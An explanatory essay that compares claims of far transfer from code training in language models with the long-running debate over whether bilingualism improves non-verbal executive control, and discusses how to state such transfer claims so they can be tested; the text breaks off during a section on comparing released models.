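# Far transfer in AI training and the lessons of the bilingual advantage debate

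## Near and far transfer in people, and how a language model is trained

Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task that comes from training on another. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, and schooling depends on it, since hardly anyone learns algebra just to do textbook exercises. More recently, it has become important in artificial intelligence. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose training material partly in the hope that it will help with tasks the material does not contain.

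Schools in many countries now teach programming, and Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2018), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, trace its popularity to the belief that it improves creativity, reasoning and mathematical skill. AI developers often say something similar, that training a language model on computer code makes it better at reasoning problems with no code in them. In both cases, the claim is that a learner who practises A does better on a test of B than it would have done without A. This is hard to establish for children, because the same child can't grow up both with and without programming lessons, whereas developers can at least keep a copy of a model from before the training. The bilingual advantage, a claim of the same form in psychology, is that using two languages improves performance on non-verbal tests of mental control. *Bilingualism, like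 other types of brain training, does not produce far transfer*, by Paap, Majoubi and colleagues, compares it with brain training, which has a disappointing record.

### How far is far?

Near transfer is transfer to tasks much like the trained one, while far transfer is transfer to tasks that share little with it on the surface. A student who knows the programming language Python and picks up JavaScript quickly shows near transfer. If the Python course also made her better at planning a journey, that would be far transfer. The terms also apply to language models. If training on Python improved a model's JavaScript, that would be near transfer, and if it improved the model's performance on logic puzzles in plain English, that would be far transfer.

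The classic account of why distance matters comes from Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, who argued in 1901 that practice at one thing improves another only so far as the two contain identical elements. Thorndike later gave the example of addition, which helps with multiplication because multiplication is largely addition. Latin also helps with French because many of the facts are the same. If this theory is right, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare. We would have no reason to expect Latin to help with calculus, however hard the Latin was.

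A weakness of the theory is that it gives no way to count elements before the experiment, so both sides of the modern debate can use it. Sceptics cite it as a reason to expect no far transfer, while Scherer and colleagues use it to argue for some, because programming and other kinds of problem solving share subskills such as breaking a problem into parts.

In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci tried to define "far" transfer. They thought a hundred years of argument had made no progress because researchers kept comparing unlike cases, and they proposed nine dimensions for classifying any case of transfer. Three concern what the learner carries over, and six concern the change of context. For example, a girl might learn in a computing lesson to find the fault in a program by changing one line at a time, then three months later, at home, use the same method to work out why her cakes sink.

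| Dimension | Where the cake falls |
|---|---|
| Learned skill | A general rule (change one thing at a time), where a fixed series of keystrokes would be a specific one |
| Performance change | Her approach to the problem, more than her speed or accuracy |
| Memory demands | High: nobody prompts her, so she must recall the rule and see that it applies |
| Knowledge domain | Computing to baking: far |
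| Physical context | Classroom to kitchen: far |
| Temporal context | Three months: fairly far |
| Functional context | Schoolwork to a hobby: far |
| Social context | Alone both times: near |
| Modality | Typing at a screen to handling flour and eggs: far |

If she had met a broken program in a second language that same afternoon, nearly every row would read "near". Part of the difficulty in the kitchen is noticing that what she learned applies there. According to *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology in education, the learner has to extract a principle from one setting and recognise that it matters in another that offers few of the same cues.

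Researchers often treat transfer less precisely than the nine dimensions allow. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review of educational psychology studies from 2003 to 2009, many of which did not define transfer. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a systematic review of trials in older adults, uses rules of thumb to sort tests into near and far because its author knew of no official method. Two teams can therefore easily classify the same transfer differently, one as far and the other as near.

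Barnett and Ceci concluded from this that a single effect size for far transfer makes no sense. Much of the best-known evidence since then consists of such effect sizes.

### What training has done for people

An effect size puts results from different tests on one scale. The usual one, g, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores within the groups. Suppose two classes of 20 pupils both average 50 points on a reasoning test, and one class then learns to program for a term. At the end the programmers average 56 and the other class 52, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The programmers gained 6 points and the others 2, so g = (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. A correction for small samples lowers this to 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 puts the average programmer ahead of about 69 per cent of the other class.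 At g = 0.1 the figure is 54 per cent, a difference a teacher would probably not notice.

The other class may have gained its 2 points from ordinary lessons, from being a few months older, or from having seen the test before. Researchers use a control group to subtract such gains. A passive control group receives no training, so it accounts for these influences but not for others. The programmers also had a novel activity, extra attention and perhaps an expectation that they would improve. An active control group receives the same amount of some other training, so both groups have the novelty and the attention, and only the content differs.

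*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier meta-analyses. It covers cognitive training, which *Cognitive Training* defines as the use of mentally demanding tasks or activities with the goal of raising general cognitive ability. The data came from 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people. Some had done working-memory exercises, in which people practice holding information in mind while using it. Others had played video games, learned music or chess, or played games that combine mental and physical exercise.

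Working-memory training improved scores on other memory tests. This near-transfer effect was 0.30, and it fell to 0.19 when Sala and colleagues kept only the studies with active controls and corrected for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. Far transfer, to tests of abilities such as reasoning, language and processing speed, was 0.12 across all the programmes before these adjustments. It fell to 0.04 with either adjustment alone and to 0.00 with both.

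The estimate of exactly zero is somewhat suspect because, when their main statistical test gave no sign of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero, which makes zeros more likely. Some categories also contain few samples, and only three chess samples had an active control. But the estimate of 0.04 from active controls alone doesn't depend on that rule, and it is already too small to matter in practice.

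Barnett and Ceci's complaint is also somewhat weaker here. If the average had combined programmes that work with programmes that don't, the effects should have differed between kinds of training, but they differed by no more than chance would produce. The average can't show how effects change over time, because so few studies tested people again later that Sala and colleagues used only scores from immediately after the training. Their conclusion that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition" therefore goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from programmes that lasted weeks or months and tested people as soon as they ended.

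Sala and colleagues also doubt the near transfer. People with a larger working memory tend to reason better, so if the exercises had enlarged working memory, reasoning should have improved too. It did not, so they infer that trainees had only become better at a certain type of memory task. The argument is good, but it assumes that a larger working memory causes better reasoning and does not just accompany it.

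Programming looks like the exception. Scherer and colleagues pooled 105 studies with 9,139 participants, most of them schoolchildren, and found a near-transfer effect of 0.75 on tests of programming and a far-transfer effect of 0.47 on tests of other skills. The far-transfer effect was largest for creative thinking (0.73), then mathematics (0.57). It was 0.37 for reasoning, and literacy did not improve. The overall far-transfer effect is about four times the uncorrected figure for cognitive training. Scherer and colleagues took it as an answer to the computer scientist Peter Denning, who had written that there was no evidence for such transfer.

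Most of the gap has to do with the control groups. About 70 per cent of the effects came from comparisons with untreated pupils. Far transfer averaged 0.64 in those comparisons and 0.15 in comparisons with treated controls.

The two meta-analyses define an active control differently, so the small figure of 0.15 doesn't show that programming has almost no effect. Sala and colleagues accepted any engaging and mentally demanding activity. Scherer and colleagues counted a control group as active only if it received alternative training aimed at a cognitive skill. In one study that tested reasoning, for instance, the control group had trained in reasoning. Beating direct practice in reasoning by 0.15 would be a fairly good result for programming. Scherer and colleagues therefore read the small figure as a sign that other kinds of training may work equally well. A better test would compare programming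 with an equally absorbing activity that does not train the tested skill. The effect would probably lie between 0.15 and 0.64, but these data are not enough to determine it.

Scherer and colleagues counted any test of something other than programming as far transfer. Several of the studies taught Logo, a language in which children write commands that draw shapes on a screen, and then tested geometry, which is close to Logo on Barnett and Ceci's knowledge-domain dimension. The effect on literacy, which overlaps only slightly with programming, was −0.02. Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted roughly this pattern, and it suggests that a good part of the 0.47 effect is nearer transfer than the label "far" implies.

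The two teams also included different studies. Sala and colleagues required a test both before and after the training, while Scherer and colleagues accepted studies that tested pupils only afterwards. Chess research shows how much such rules can matter. An earlier meta-analysis of 24 chess studies had reported an effect of 0.34. Sala and colleagues excluded 18 of those studies under their stricter rules and added three new samples. The resulting nine samples gave an effect of 0.13.

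Other features of the programming studies call for caution:

- Ten of the effect sizes, all from five studies, ran from 2.10 to 8.63, which is hard to believe of any school course. Without the extreme values the far-transfer effect drops to 0.39.
- Published studies showed larger far-transfer effects (0.58) than dissertations, conference papers and the like (0.43), although this difference disappeared along with the extreme values.
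- Courses lasted anywhere from 2 to 120 hours, and the longer ones produced no larger effects. If programming were slowly building up a general ability, one would expect the hours to count for something.

Scherer and colleagues acknowledge some publication bias but doubt that it explains the main result, and they are probably right. Learning to program seems to help with tasks that resemble programming, but the evidence that it improves thinking in general is much weaker.

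### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable values, often many billions of them. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training changes the values in stages, and a transfer claim can concern any one of these stages.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model goes through a huge corpus of web pages, books, computer code and other text, predicting each next piece. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the values to make the pieces that actually came next more probable. The corpus is so broad that a pretrained model has already been trained on most kinds of task in some form. This makes distance harder to judge than it is for a child in a first programming class, because a test that looks remote from the later training may closely resemble something in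 the corpus.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example answers, which it learns to imitate. The examples might be helpful replies to questions, worked solutions to math problems, or polite refusals of dangerous requests. The procedure is much the same as in pretraining, but developers use far less text and choose it more carefully.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. The model attempts a problem, usually several times, and each attempt is scored by a program that checks the final number, a set of tests that runs the code, or a second model that estimates what people would prefer. The algorithm then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write example solutions, as long as there is a way to tell good answers from bad.

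The base model is the model before the training whose effect a researcher wants to measure. Many people in the field use the term only for a model that has had no training after pretraining. In the broader sense, a study of reinforcement learning may well start from a base model that has already been fine-tuned.

To measure a change, researchers run both versions of the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring them. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers. A benchmark does for models roughly what a standard reasoning test does for pupils, and in both cases the test's name doesn't guarantee what it measures.

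Training also involves chance. The order of the training examples is random, and so are the model's starting values when training starts from scratch. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models, with somewhat different scores. If such runs typically land 2 points apart on a benchmark, a 1-point gain from a single run could easily be due to the seed alone.

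An ablation is an experiment that removes one ingredient of training and measures what changes. Researchers can test what code contributes by pretraining one model on a corpus with code and another on a corpus without it, then giving both the same reasoning benchmark. The second model is the control group. As with the pupils, the result may depend heavily on what the control group is trained on in place of the code.

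## How the bilingual advantage was proposed, tested and disputed

Until the 1960s, most psychologists who studied the question thought that speaking two languages was bad for children. Bilingual children scored lower on intelligence tests, especially verbal ones, and some researchers attributed this to "mental confusion". Bialystok (2012) prefers Kenji Hakuta's 1986 explanation that the children had taken the tests in a language they had only just started to learn. Their low scores probably reflected a poor command of that language more than poor reasoning.

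In 1962 Elizabeth Peal and Wallace Lambert of McGill University found the opposite when they gave intelligence tests to ten-year-olds in Montreal. The children who spoke both French and English did better than those who spoke one language, on both verbal and non-verbal tests. Peal and Lambert admitted they couldn't tell whether bilingualism had helped the children's intelligence or the more intelligent children had become bilingual.

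Their result for non-verbal intelligence has not held up well. Paap and Majoubi (2025), in *Voir La Vie Sans Rose-Colored Glasses*, cite a pooled analysis of 79 studies (6,077 participants) that found no difference between bilinguals and monolinguals on non-verbal intelligence tests. All 79 studies came from the laboratory of Ellen Bialystok, a psychologist at York University in Toronto and the best-known proponent of the bilingual advantage. But by then the claim had moved from intelligence to attention and control.

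### From two languages to better control

In 1992 Bialystok reported that bilingual children were better than others at ignoring misleading information in a problem, but no better at taking in its facts. She and others built their explanation on evidence that both of a bilingual's languages stay active even when the speaker is using only one. A French–English speaker who wants to say "dog" also activates *chien*, and has to keep it out of her English sentence. In 1998 the psychologist David Green proposed that she suppresses it with her executive functions, the mental control that people use to hold a goal, resist distraction and switch between tasks. Bialystok, Craik and colleagues argued in *Bilingualism, Aging, and Cognitive Control* (2004) that, if so, bilinguals have had "massive practice" at suppression, and the benefit might extend well beyond language.

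Paap and Majoubi, critics of the hypothesis, list three things that must be true for it to hold. Managing two languages must routinely use a general control mechanism, that mechanism must get stronger with use, and the non-verbal test must draw on it too. If any of these is false, there is no particular reason to expect bilinguals to do better on the test.

### The Simon and flanker tasks

To test the idea, researchers needed a task that involves distraction but no language. The most common choice was the Simon task. In one version from 2004, a cross appears in the middle of a screen for 0.8 seconds, the screen goes blank for a quarter of a second, and then a red or blue square appears on the left or the right. The participant presses a left-hand key for blue and a right-hand key for red. The square's position is irrelevant, but people find it hard to ignore. They respond faster when the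 square is on the same side as the correct key (a congruent trial) than when it is on the opposite side (an incongruent trial). Here are four trials from an invented participant:

| Square | Correct key | Type of trial | Response time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, on the left | Left | Congruent | 410 |
| Red, on the left | Right | Incongruent | 465 |
| Red, on the right | Right | Congruent | 430 |
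| Blue, on the right | Left | Incongruent | 475 |

A participant who averages 420 milliseconds on congruent trials and 470 on incongruent ones has an interference score of 50 milliseconds. In the Simon task, this score is also called the Simon effect. A smaller score is supposed to mean better control.

The flanker task uses a row of five arrows. The participant presses left or right to match the middle arrow, while the other four point the same way (congruent) or the opposite way (incongruent). If she takes 480 milliseconds on congruent trials and 560 on incongruent ones, her interference score is the difference, 80 milliseconds.

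Another participant might average 370 milliseconds on congruent Simon trials and 420 on incongruent ones. He is 50 milliseconds faster than the first participant on both, but his interference score is the same as hers. If bilingualism improves the ability to suppress distractions, it should shrink the interference score. Being faster on both kinds of trial isn't evidence of better suppression, because a congruent trial contains nothing to suppress.

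### The experiments of 2004

Bialystok and colleagues ran three experiments with the Simon task. The first had 40 participants, 20 aged 30 to 54 and 20 aged 60 to 88. In each age group, ten people spoke only English and lived in Canada, and ten spoke Tamil and English and lived in India. Each person did only 28 trials.

The second experiment had 94 participants, including bilinguals from Hong Kong and Canada, and 192 trials across four versions of the task. In the third, ten monolinguals and ten French–English bilinguals from the same Canadian community repeated the two-colour Simon task for ten blocks of 24 trials.

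| Experiment and group | Monolinguals' Simon effect (ms) | Bilinguals' Simon effect (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| First, aged 30–54 | 535 | 40 |
| First, aged 60–88 | 1,713 | 748 |
| Second, aged 30–58 (two colours) | 123 | 8 |
| Second, aged 60–80 (two colours) | 583 | 212 |
| Third, aged 30–55, first block | 234 | 23 |
| Third, aged 30–55, tenth block | 12 | 8 |

The differences between bilinguals and monolinguals were very large. In the second experiment, the position of the square hardly slowed the younger bilinguals. When the squares appeared in the centre of the screen, with no position to ignore, bilinguals and monolinguals were equally fast, which suggests that the bilinguals weren't simply faster in general. The gap between younger and older participants was also smaller among bilinguals, and Bialystok and colleagues concluded that a lifetime of managing two languages offsets part of the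 decline in control that comes with age.

Some of the results didn't fit the theory so well. Bilinguals were also faster on congruent trials and when four colours appeared in the centre of the screen, a version that taxes memory because it has four rules to remember. Neither case involves a misleading position, so Bialystok and colleagues suggested that the benefit might extend to executive control in general.

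In the third experiment, the monolinguals had caught up by the tenth block. Half of them did the Simon task and then the four-colour task, and half did them in the reverse order. Practice on the first task gave neither half a reliable head start on the second. So 240 trials of direct practice on one demanding task did not transfer to another, even though the hypothesis requires practice with languages to transfer to both. But each subgroup had only five people, and a few minutes of practice is hardly comparable to a lifetime of bilingualism.

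### Reviews and failures to replicate

Raymond Klein, who had co-authored the 2004 paper, reviewed the evidence with his colleague Matthew Hilchey in *Are there bilingual advantages on nonlinguistic interference tasks?* (Hilchey and Klein, 2011). They examined thirteen studies that had used Simon or flanker tasks and found the advantage in suppressing distraction "sporadic at best".

They were puzzled by the size of the 2004 effects. The Simon effect in older adults normally peaks at about 70 milliseconds, but it was 1,713 milliseconds for the older monolinguals in the first experiment. Differences other than language between the Canadians and Indians being compared could also have affected the results. In young children, no study had found a significant difference in the Simon effect between bilinguals and monolinguals. In young adults, the differences on standard tasks were absent or disappeared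 with practice. The largest study, by Albert Costa and colleagues in 2008, compared 100 bilinguals with 100 monolinguals on a flanker task. The bilinguals' advantage was about 16 milliseconds in the first two blocks of trials and about 3 milliseconds in the last.

One later study of older adults did find a clear bilingual advantage on the interference score, but such scores can be misleading. The bilinguals averaged 741 milliseconds on both congruent and incongruent trials, so their Simon effect was zero. The monolinguals averaged 691 milliseconds on congruent trials and 751 on incongruent ones, an effect of 60 milliseconds. The bilinguals were only 10 milliseconds faster on the incongruent trials, where better suppression ought to help, and the other 50 milliseconds of their advantage came from being slower on the congruent trials.

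Hilchey and Klein still saw some support for a bilingual advantage. In most of the studies, bilinguals were faster on both congruent and incongruent trials, which Hilchey and Klein took as a sign of a broader improvement in executive processing. By 2015, the evidence had led Klein to doubt this broader improvement as well.

Kenneth Paap, who became the most persistent critic, was at first an enthusiast. At a conference in 2009 he heard five talks in a row about the cognitive benefits of bilingualism and decided to study those benefits in his new laboratory at San Francisco State University. He expected to replicate the Simon result and then build on it. In 2013 he and Zachary Greenberg published three studies in which 273 participants took the Simon task and three others. The studies found no coherent evidence of an advantage. Paap and Majoubi report that the laboratory has not found one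 in fifteen years of trying.

Much larger studies followed. Anthony Dick and colleagues (2019) used data on about 4,500 American children aged nine and ten and found little sign of an advantage in inhibition, attention or switching between tasks. Emily Nichols and colleagues (2020) gave more than 11,000 adults twelve tests online. Bilinguals did better on one test and monolinguals on four, but these differences disappeared when the researchers compared people with similar backgrounds. But Andree Hartanto and colleagues (2019) studied over 18,000 children and found that those from bilingual homes did better on tests of executive function.

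Bialystok objects that asking how many languages someone speaks lumps together very different people. A woman who switches between Spanish and English all day counts the same as a man who rarely uses the Spanish he learned at school. The objection is fair, so the large studies could have missed an effect limited to certain bilinguals. But a benefit as large as the one reported in 2004 would be hard to miss in a sample of thousands, even if only a modest share of bilinguals had it.

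### A changing mechanism

Bialystok's explanation has changed several times. In 1992 it was selective attention. In her 2001 book *Bilingualism in Development* it was inhibition, which she called "the essential factor" in bilingual children's performance. The 2004 results then suggested something broader. Von Bastian, Souza and Gade (2016) describe another version, in which switching between languages trains the ability to switch between tasks. In yet another, bilingualism improves mental flexibility so generally that the benefit may not show up on any single test, and researchers should look for it in what many different tests have in common. These versions make different predictions, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

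The next candidate was disengagement, the ability to let go of something that no longer matters. In 2017 John Grundy, Bialystok and others accepted that the bilinguals in their data did not have smaller flanker effects, and looked instead at how each trial affects the next. Suppose a participant's flanker effect is 80 milliseconds after a congruent trial and 50 after an incongruent one, because the misleading arrows have made her more careful. This 30-millisecond difference is the congruency-sequence effect. Grundy and colleagues reasoned that people who disengage quickly from the last trial should show a smaller difference, and in two experiments bilinguals did.

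Paap and Majoubi cite a review that reported ten failures to replicate this result, five with the flanker task and five with the Simon task, all with larger samples than the original. None of the ten found a significant difference between the language groups, and in eight of them monolinguals had the slightly smaller sequence effect. A further study compared 105 bilingual children with 105 monolingual children of the same age, memory span and family circumstances, and also found no difference. Even if the original result had been replicated, it isn't clear that a smaller sequence effect would be an advantage, because staying alert helps when two incongruent trials come in a row.

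Other evidence for faster disengagement has also been hard to replicate. One team found that bilinguals were faster at finding a green triangle among purple triangles and blue diamonds. When Paap's laboratory closely repeated the experiment, the groups differed by less than 2 milliseconds in how much each extra distractor slowed the search. Another team showed people a drawing that gradually turned into something else, and bilinguals noticed the new object sooner. Paap's laboratory could not replicate that result with a larger sample of young adults, although two earlier studies with children had also found a bilingual advantage on tasks with ambiguous pictures.

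### Adaptation or transfer?

Bialystok (2024), in *Bilingualism modifies cognition through adaptation, not transfer*, gives up the idea that a specific language skill carries over to non-verbal tasks. She thinks that much of the evidence is incompatible with it, and that transfer between such different domains is unlikely anyway. One example is bilinguals' speed on congruent trials, where they have nothing to inhibit. Another is that some studies have found that babies from bilingual homes are quicker to shift their gaze when a reward moves, even though babies who can't talk yet have had no practice at keeping the wrong word out of a sentence.

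On Bialystok's new account, living with two languages makes the attention system itself more efficient. The benefit should then depend on how much attention a test demands, whereas the benefit from transferring a specific skill should depend on how similar the test is to managing two languages. Young adults may find the Simon task too easy for any advantage to show, just as a fit person and an unfit one take about the same time to walk to the corner shop and differ obviously only when they have to run.

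Paap and Majoubi reply that the choice between "transfer" and "adaptation" is mostly a matter of emphasis. If managing two languages makes people better at non-verbal tests, that is far transfer, whether the cause is a specific skill or a more efficient attention system. This seems right. "Adaptation" is a proposal about how the improvement happens, so a failure to find any improvement counts against it too.

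Researchers can test the prediction about demanding tasks, and they often use the n-back task, in which people see a series of items and say whether each one matches the item a certain number of steps earlier. Comparing each item with the one two steps back is considerably harder than comparing it with the last one. In a study of 64 young adults, performance fell more steeply for monolinguals than for bilinguals as the task got harder, as Bialystok would expect. But a larger study compared 176 monolinguals, 115 people who had become bilingual early and 150 who had done so later. It combined several memory tests, including two-back tasks so hard that accuracy averaged about 55 per cent. The early bilinguals did no better than the monolinguals, while the late bilinguals did better than both, which is odd if the advantage comes from years of practice. The researchers suggested that people with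 good control may be more likely to succeed at learning a language later in life.

Paap and Majoubi also complain that proponents accept the Simon and flanker tasks as evidence when bilinguals do better on them but call the tasks too easy when they don't. Proponents could answer this objection by saying in advance how demanding a task has to be. Without such a threshold, it is hard to see what result could count against the adaptation account.

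Newer criticism concerns the first of the three conditions, that managing two languages uses general control at all. Giacomo Spinelli and Simone Sulpizio (2024) tested this condition on Italian speakers who had learned English. The Psychonomic Society's *Benefits of being bilingual?* explains the experiment, which relies on a known pattern in the Stroop task, where people name the colour of the ink in which a colour word appears. Saying "green" when the word RED appears in green ink takes extra time. This delay shrinks when mismatches are frequent, because people adjust their control to the amount of conflict they expect. In this study, the delay was 97 milliseconds when mismatches were rare and 63 when they were common.

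Spinelli and Sulpizio then looked for the same adjustment in language. Their participants named pictures in English, and some of the names resembled the Italian ones ("elephant", *elefante*) while others did not ("horse", *cavallo*). The dissimilar names took about 87 milliseconds longer, as expected if Italian was interfering. But the delay was the same whether dissimilar names were rare or common. The participants did adjust their control in the Stroop task, but apparently not to keep Italian out of their English. Naming single pictures is very different from holding a conversation, and people may well use more control when they talk to someone who could answer in either language. Still, the field needs more experiments like this one, because it tests a step in the argument instead of comparing two groups of people.

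Paap and Majoubi think that fluent bilinguals keep their languages apart with automatic habits specific to language, and Spinelli and Sulpizio's result fits this fairly well. They also suggest that any benefit may be hard to detect because education, music, exercise and much else may also improve control, leaving little for a second language to add. Their third reason is weaker. They infer that bilingualism has little room to make a difference from a large twin study that put the heritability of general executive function at 99 per cent. But heritability describes how much of the existing variation between people is associated with their genes. Height is also highly heritable, yet better nutrition has made whole populations taller.

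### Present positions

Researchers such as Paap conclude that bilingualism has no general effect on executive function, or one too small to matter. They rely on large null studies, failed replications and meta-analyses in which a small average advantage shrinks towards zero after correction for publication bias. Defenders reply that if there were no effect, monolinguals should outperform bilinguals about as often as the reverse, yet significant results favouring monolinguals are rare. Selective reporting could produce the same imbalance, however, if researchers who expect a bilingual advantage are less keen to pursue results that favour monolinguals. The meta-analyses also differ in their findings. *Associations Between Second-Language Proficiency and Executive Functions in Autistic and Neurotypical Children* contrasts two of them, both about children. One covered 143 studies and found a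 small advantage that remained after correction for publication bias, while the other covered 149 and found that the advantage became negligible.

Many defenders now make a narrower claim, that the benefit appears only for some experiences, ages or tasks. In *Multilingualism is associated with small task-specific advantages in cognitive performance*, Achaa-Amankwaa, Kushnereva and colleagues (2023) tested 528 Germans over 60, because reports of an advantage are more consistent in older people. After allowing for education and daily activity, they found that people who spoke two or more languages were better at suppressing interference by 0.30 standard deviations. They also found advantages of 0.19 standard deviations in working memory and in listing words that begin with a given letter, but the evidence for these was weak. They found no clear difference in switching between concepts or in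 listing words from a category.

The effect behind the narrower claim is probably small. Whether someone spoke another language explained an extra 1.8 per cent of the variation in suppressing interference, and less than 1 per cent in the other tasks. Among the multilinguals, performance was unrelated to how well they spoke their languages or how early they had learned the second one. If practice at managing languages were responsible, people with more practice would be expected to do better, but the test of this was limited because only 4 per cent of the multilinguals had begun a second language before the age of six.

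Dentella, Masullo and Leivada (2024), in *Bilingual disadvantages are systematically compensated by bilingual advantages across tasks and populations*, argue instead that bilingualism involves a trade-off. Bilinguals tend to be slower at naming things and to produce fewer words from a category, and on this view benefits elsewhere compensate for these disadvantages. In a review of 39 studies with 7,830 participants, Dentella and colleagues found no evidence that advantages and disadvantages differed in frequency. They had searched for papers containing the words "bilingual" and "disadvantage", which could easily have affected the balance, although they got the same result with data from two earlier meta-analyses. A more serious problem is that counting results ignores their size. Equal numbers of advantages and disadvantages don't show that one compensates for the other, and treating every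 disadvantage as indirect evidence of a hidden advantage makes the idea very hard to refute.

The claims about brain ageing are separate from those about task performance, since bilingualism could delay dementia without improving young adults' scores on a flanker task. The best-known result comes from a 2007 study by Bialystok and colleagues of 184 patients at a memory clinic in Toronto, about half of them bilingual. Hilchey and Klein recount that symptoms of dementia had begun 4.1 years later in the bilinguals. Because the study sampled clinic patients, anything that affects who comes to a clinic, and when, could have affected the result.

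A 2025 study in *Nature Aging*, led by Lucia Amoruso of the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language, covered about 86,000 people in 27 European countries. Her team used data on health, education and everyday abilities to estimate whether each person was ageing faster or slower than expected. People seemed to age more slowly in countries where speaking several languages is common. But countries differ in many other ways, and a comparison between them can't show that the people who aged slowly were the ones who spoke several languages.

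StudyFinds' *Speaking Another Language Could Slow Aging in the Brain* (2026) describes a study that Amoruso presented at a European neuroscience conference in July 2026. The team recorded the faint magnetic fields that active brain cells produce in 728 people and used AI to work out what brain connectivity normally looks like at each age. They then applied this "brain clock" to another 144 people from the Basque region, who spoke between one and four languages. The brains of people who spoke two languages looked about six years younger for their age than those of people who spoke one. The difference was about seven years for three languages and thirteen for four.

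Higher proficiency and earlier learning were also associated with younger-looking brains, whereas neither was related to test scores in the German study. Amoruso's team accounted for age, sex and education but could not rule out differences in lifestyle or social life. The 144 participants were divided among four groups, so the thirteen-year figure in particular may rest on very few people.

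## Stating the claim and choosing the comparison

The bilingual debate has lasted so long partly because the two sides disagree about what would settle it. Paap and Majoubi contrast discovery science with theory-testing science. In discovery science, researchers explore varied data without committing to a yes-or-no hypothesis, and they learn that something can be true. In theory-testing science, a theory implies that something must be true under stated conditions, so a failure to find it counts against the theory.

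Paap and Majoubi see a use for both exploratory and confirmatory research. Exploration can suggest which bilingual experiences go with which benefits, and researchers can then test this on new data. People go wrong when they defend an exploratory claim as though it had already passed a test. No number of null results can refute "Bilingualism can improve attention", because each study may have picked the wrong bilinguals, age or task. Defenders of the claim can also change the proposed mechanism after each failure, as Bialystok did.

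The claim that code improves reasoning has the same weakness. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) cites Fu and Khot's 2022 speculation that training on code had helped later versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with complex reasoning. In 2024, Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that code did not improve models' performance on tasks borrowed from cognitive psychology. Both could be right, because the claim doesn't specify which code, what kind of reasoning or how large an improvement.

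### Writing a claim that can fail

A testable transfer claim specifies the training data, the target ability, the distance between them, the size of the gain, what the training replaces, and a result that would refute the claim. The table shows "code improves reasoning" in this form for an invented model whose corpus contains one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Part of the claim | "Code improves reasoning", rewritten |
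|---|---|
| Training data | 250 billion tokens of public source code, comments included, mixed in throughout pretraining |
| Target ability | Deduction in several steps, measured by accuracy on a fixed set of logic puzzles in plain English |
| Distance | Far: the puzzles contain no code and no computing vocabulary, though both require keeping track of conditions |
| Size of gain | At least 3 percentage points |
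| What it replaces | 250 billion tokens of ordinary web text |
| Refuting result | An estimated gain whose whole margin of error lies below 3 points |

The claim needs to describe the training data in detail. Source code usually contains comments in English, and Petty and colleagues suspect that seeing code next to a description of what it does may matter for tasks outside programming. If so, training on code without comments is a different kind of training from training on code with them.

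"Bilingualism" is vaguer still. Paap and Majoubi discuss an example of Bialystok's in which frequent use of both languages improves attention but knowing the second language well does not. Researchers would find an advantage if they defined bilinguals by how often they use their languages, but might not if they defined them by proficiency. Paap and Majoubi point out that measuring bilingualism on a continuous scale wouldn't help, since the researchers would still have to choose what to measure.

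The claim needs a minimum gain because no experiment can rule out a tiny effect. Without a minimum, a gain of 0.2 points would confirm the claim and almost nothing could refute it. The 3-point minimum is a judgement about what gain is worth having. A developer might choose it because better filtering of the web text would produce about the same gain. If the experiment finds a gain of 1 point, give or take 1.5, the claim has failed. A gain of 2 points, give or take 2, leaves it undecided.

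It's also best to state the distance before seeing any results, because afterwards it's tempting to describe whichever test improved as far transfer. If the claim fails, its supporters may reply that code helps only larger models, or only on harder puzzles. They may be right, but that is a new claim, and they need new data to test it.

### What else differs between the groups

The ideal experiment on bilingualism would assign babies at random to grow up with one language or two. Researchers can't do that, so they compare people who became bilingual for reasons that often involve migration, money and schooling. Canada selects many of its immigrants partly for their education, so a bilingual child in Toronto may well have parents with university degrees. The parents of a bilingual child in an American city may earn less and have left school earlier than their monolingual neighbours. Other children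 are bilingual because their parents chose a school that teaches in two languages. Differences like these can make bilinguals look better or worse than they would if language were the only difference.

Ability can also determine who becomes bilingual. Peal and Lambert raised this possibility about the children in their Montreal study, and Paap argues that their selection criteria probably placed the more intelligent children in the bilingual group. The children attended French-language schools, and Peal and Lambert classified them partly by their English vocabulary. A French-speaking ten-year-old who knows a lot of English is probably good at learning words. A classmate who has heard as much English but remembered less of it could end up in the monolingual group. The groups would then score differently on an intelligence test even if bilingualism had no effect.

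The usual remedy is matching, which pairs each bilingual with a similar monolingual. One study matched 105 pairs of children from a pool of 492 in Canada, China and Lebanon. It matched them on family circumstances, measured by income and the parents' jobs and education, so any difference between the groups would have been hard to attribute to family income.

But matching controls only for what the researchers measured. Two children with equally well-off parents may still differ in their family's migration history, the quality of their schools or their talent for languages. Matching can also hide part of the benefit. If bilingualism improved memory for digits, pairing children with equal digit memory would remove that improvement from the comparison. Finally, matching leaves out children without a match, here 282 of the 492, so the result may not hold for them.

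### Comparing released models

Developers can choose what training a model gets, but many studies compare models that companies have already released. Suppose a model trained on code beats one trained without it. The two models probably also differ in size, the amount and quality of their training text, and later fine-tuning, and companies often keep these details secret.

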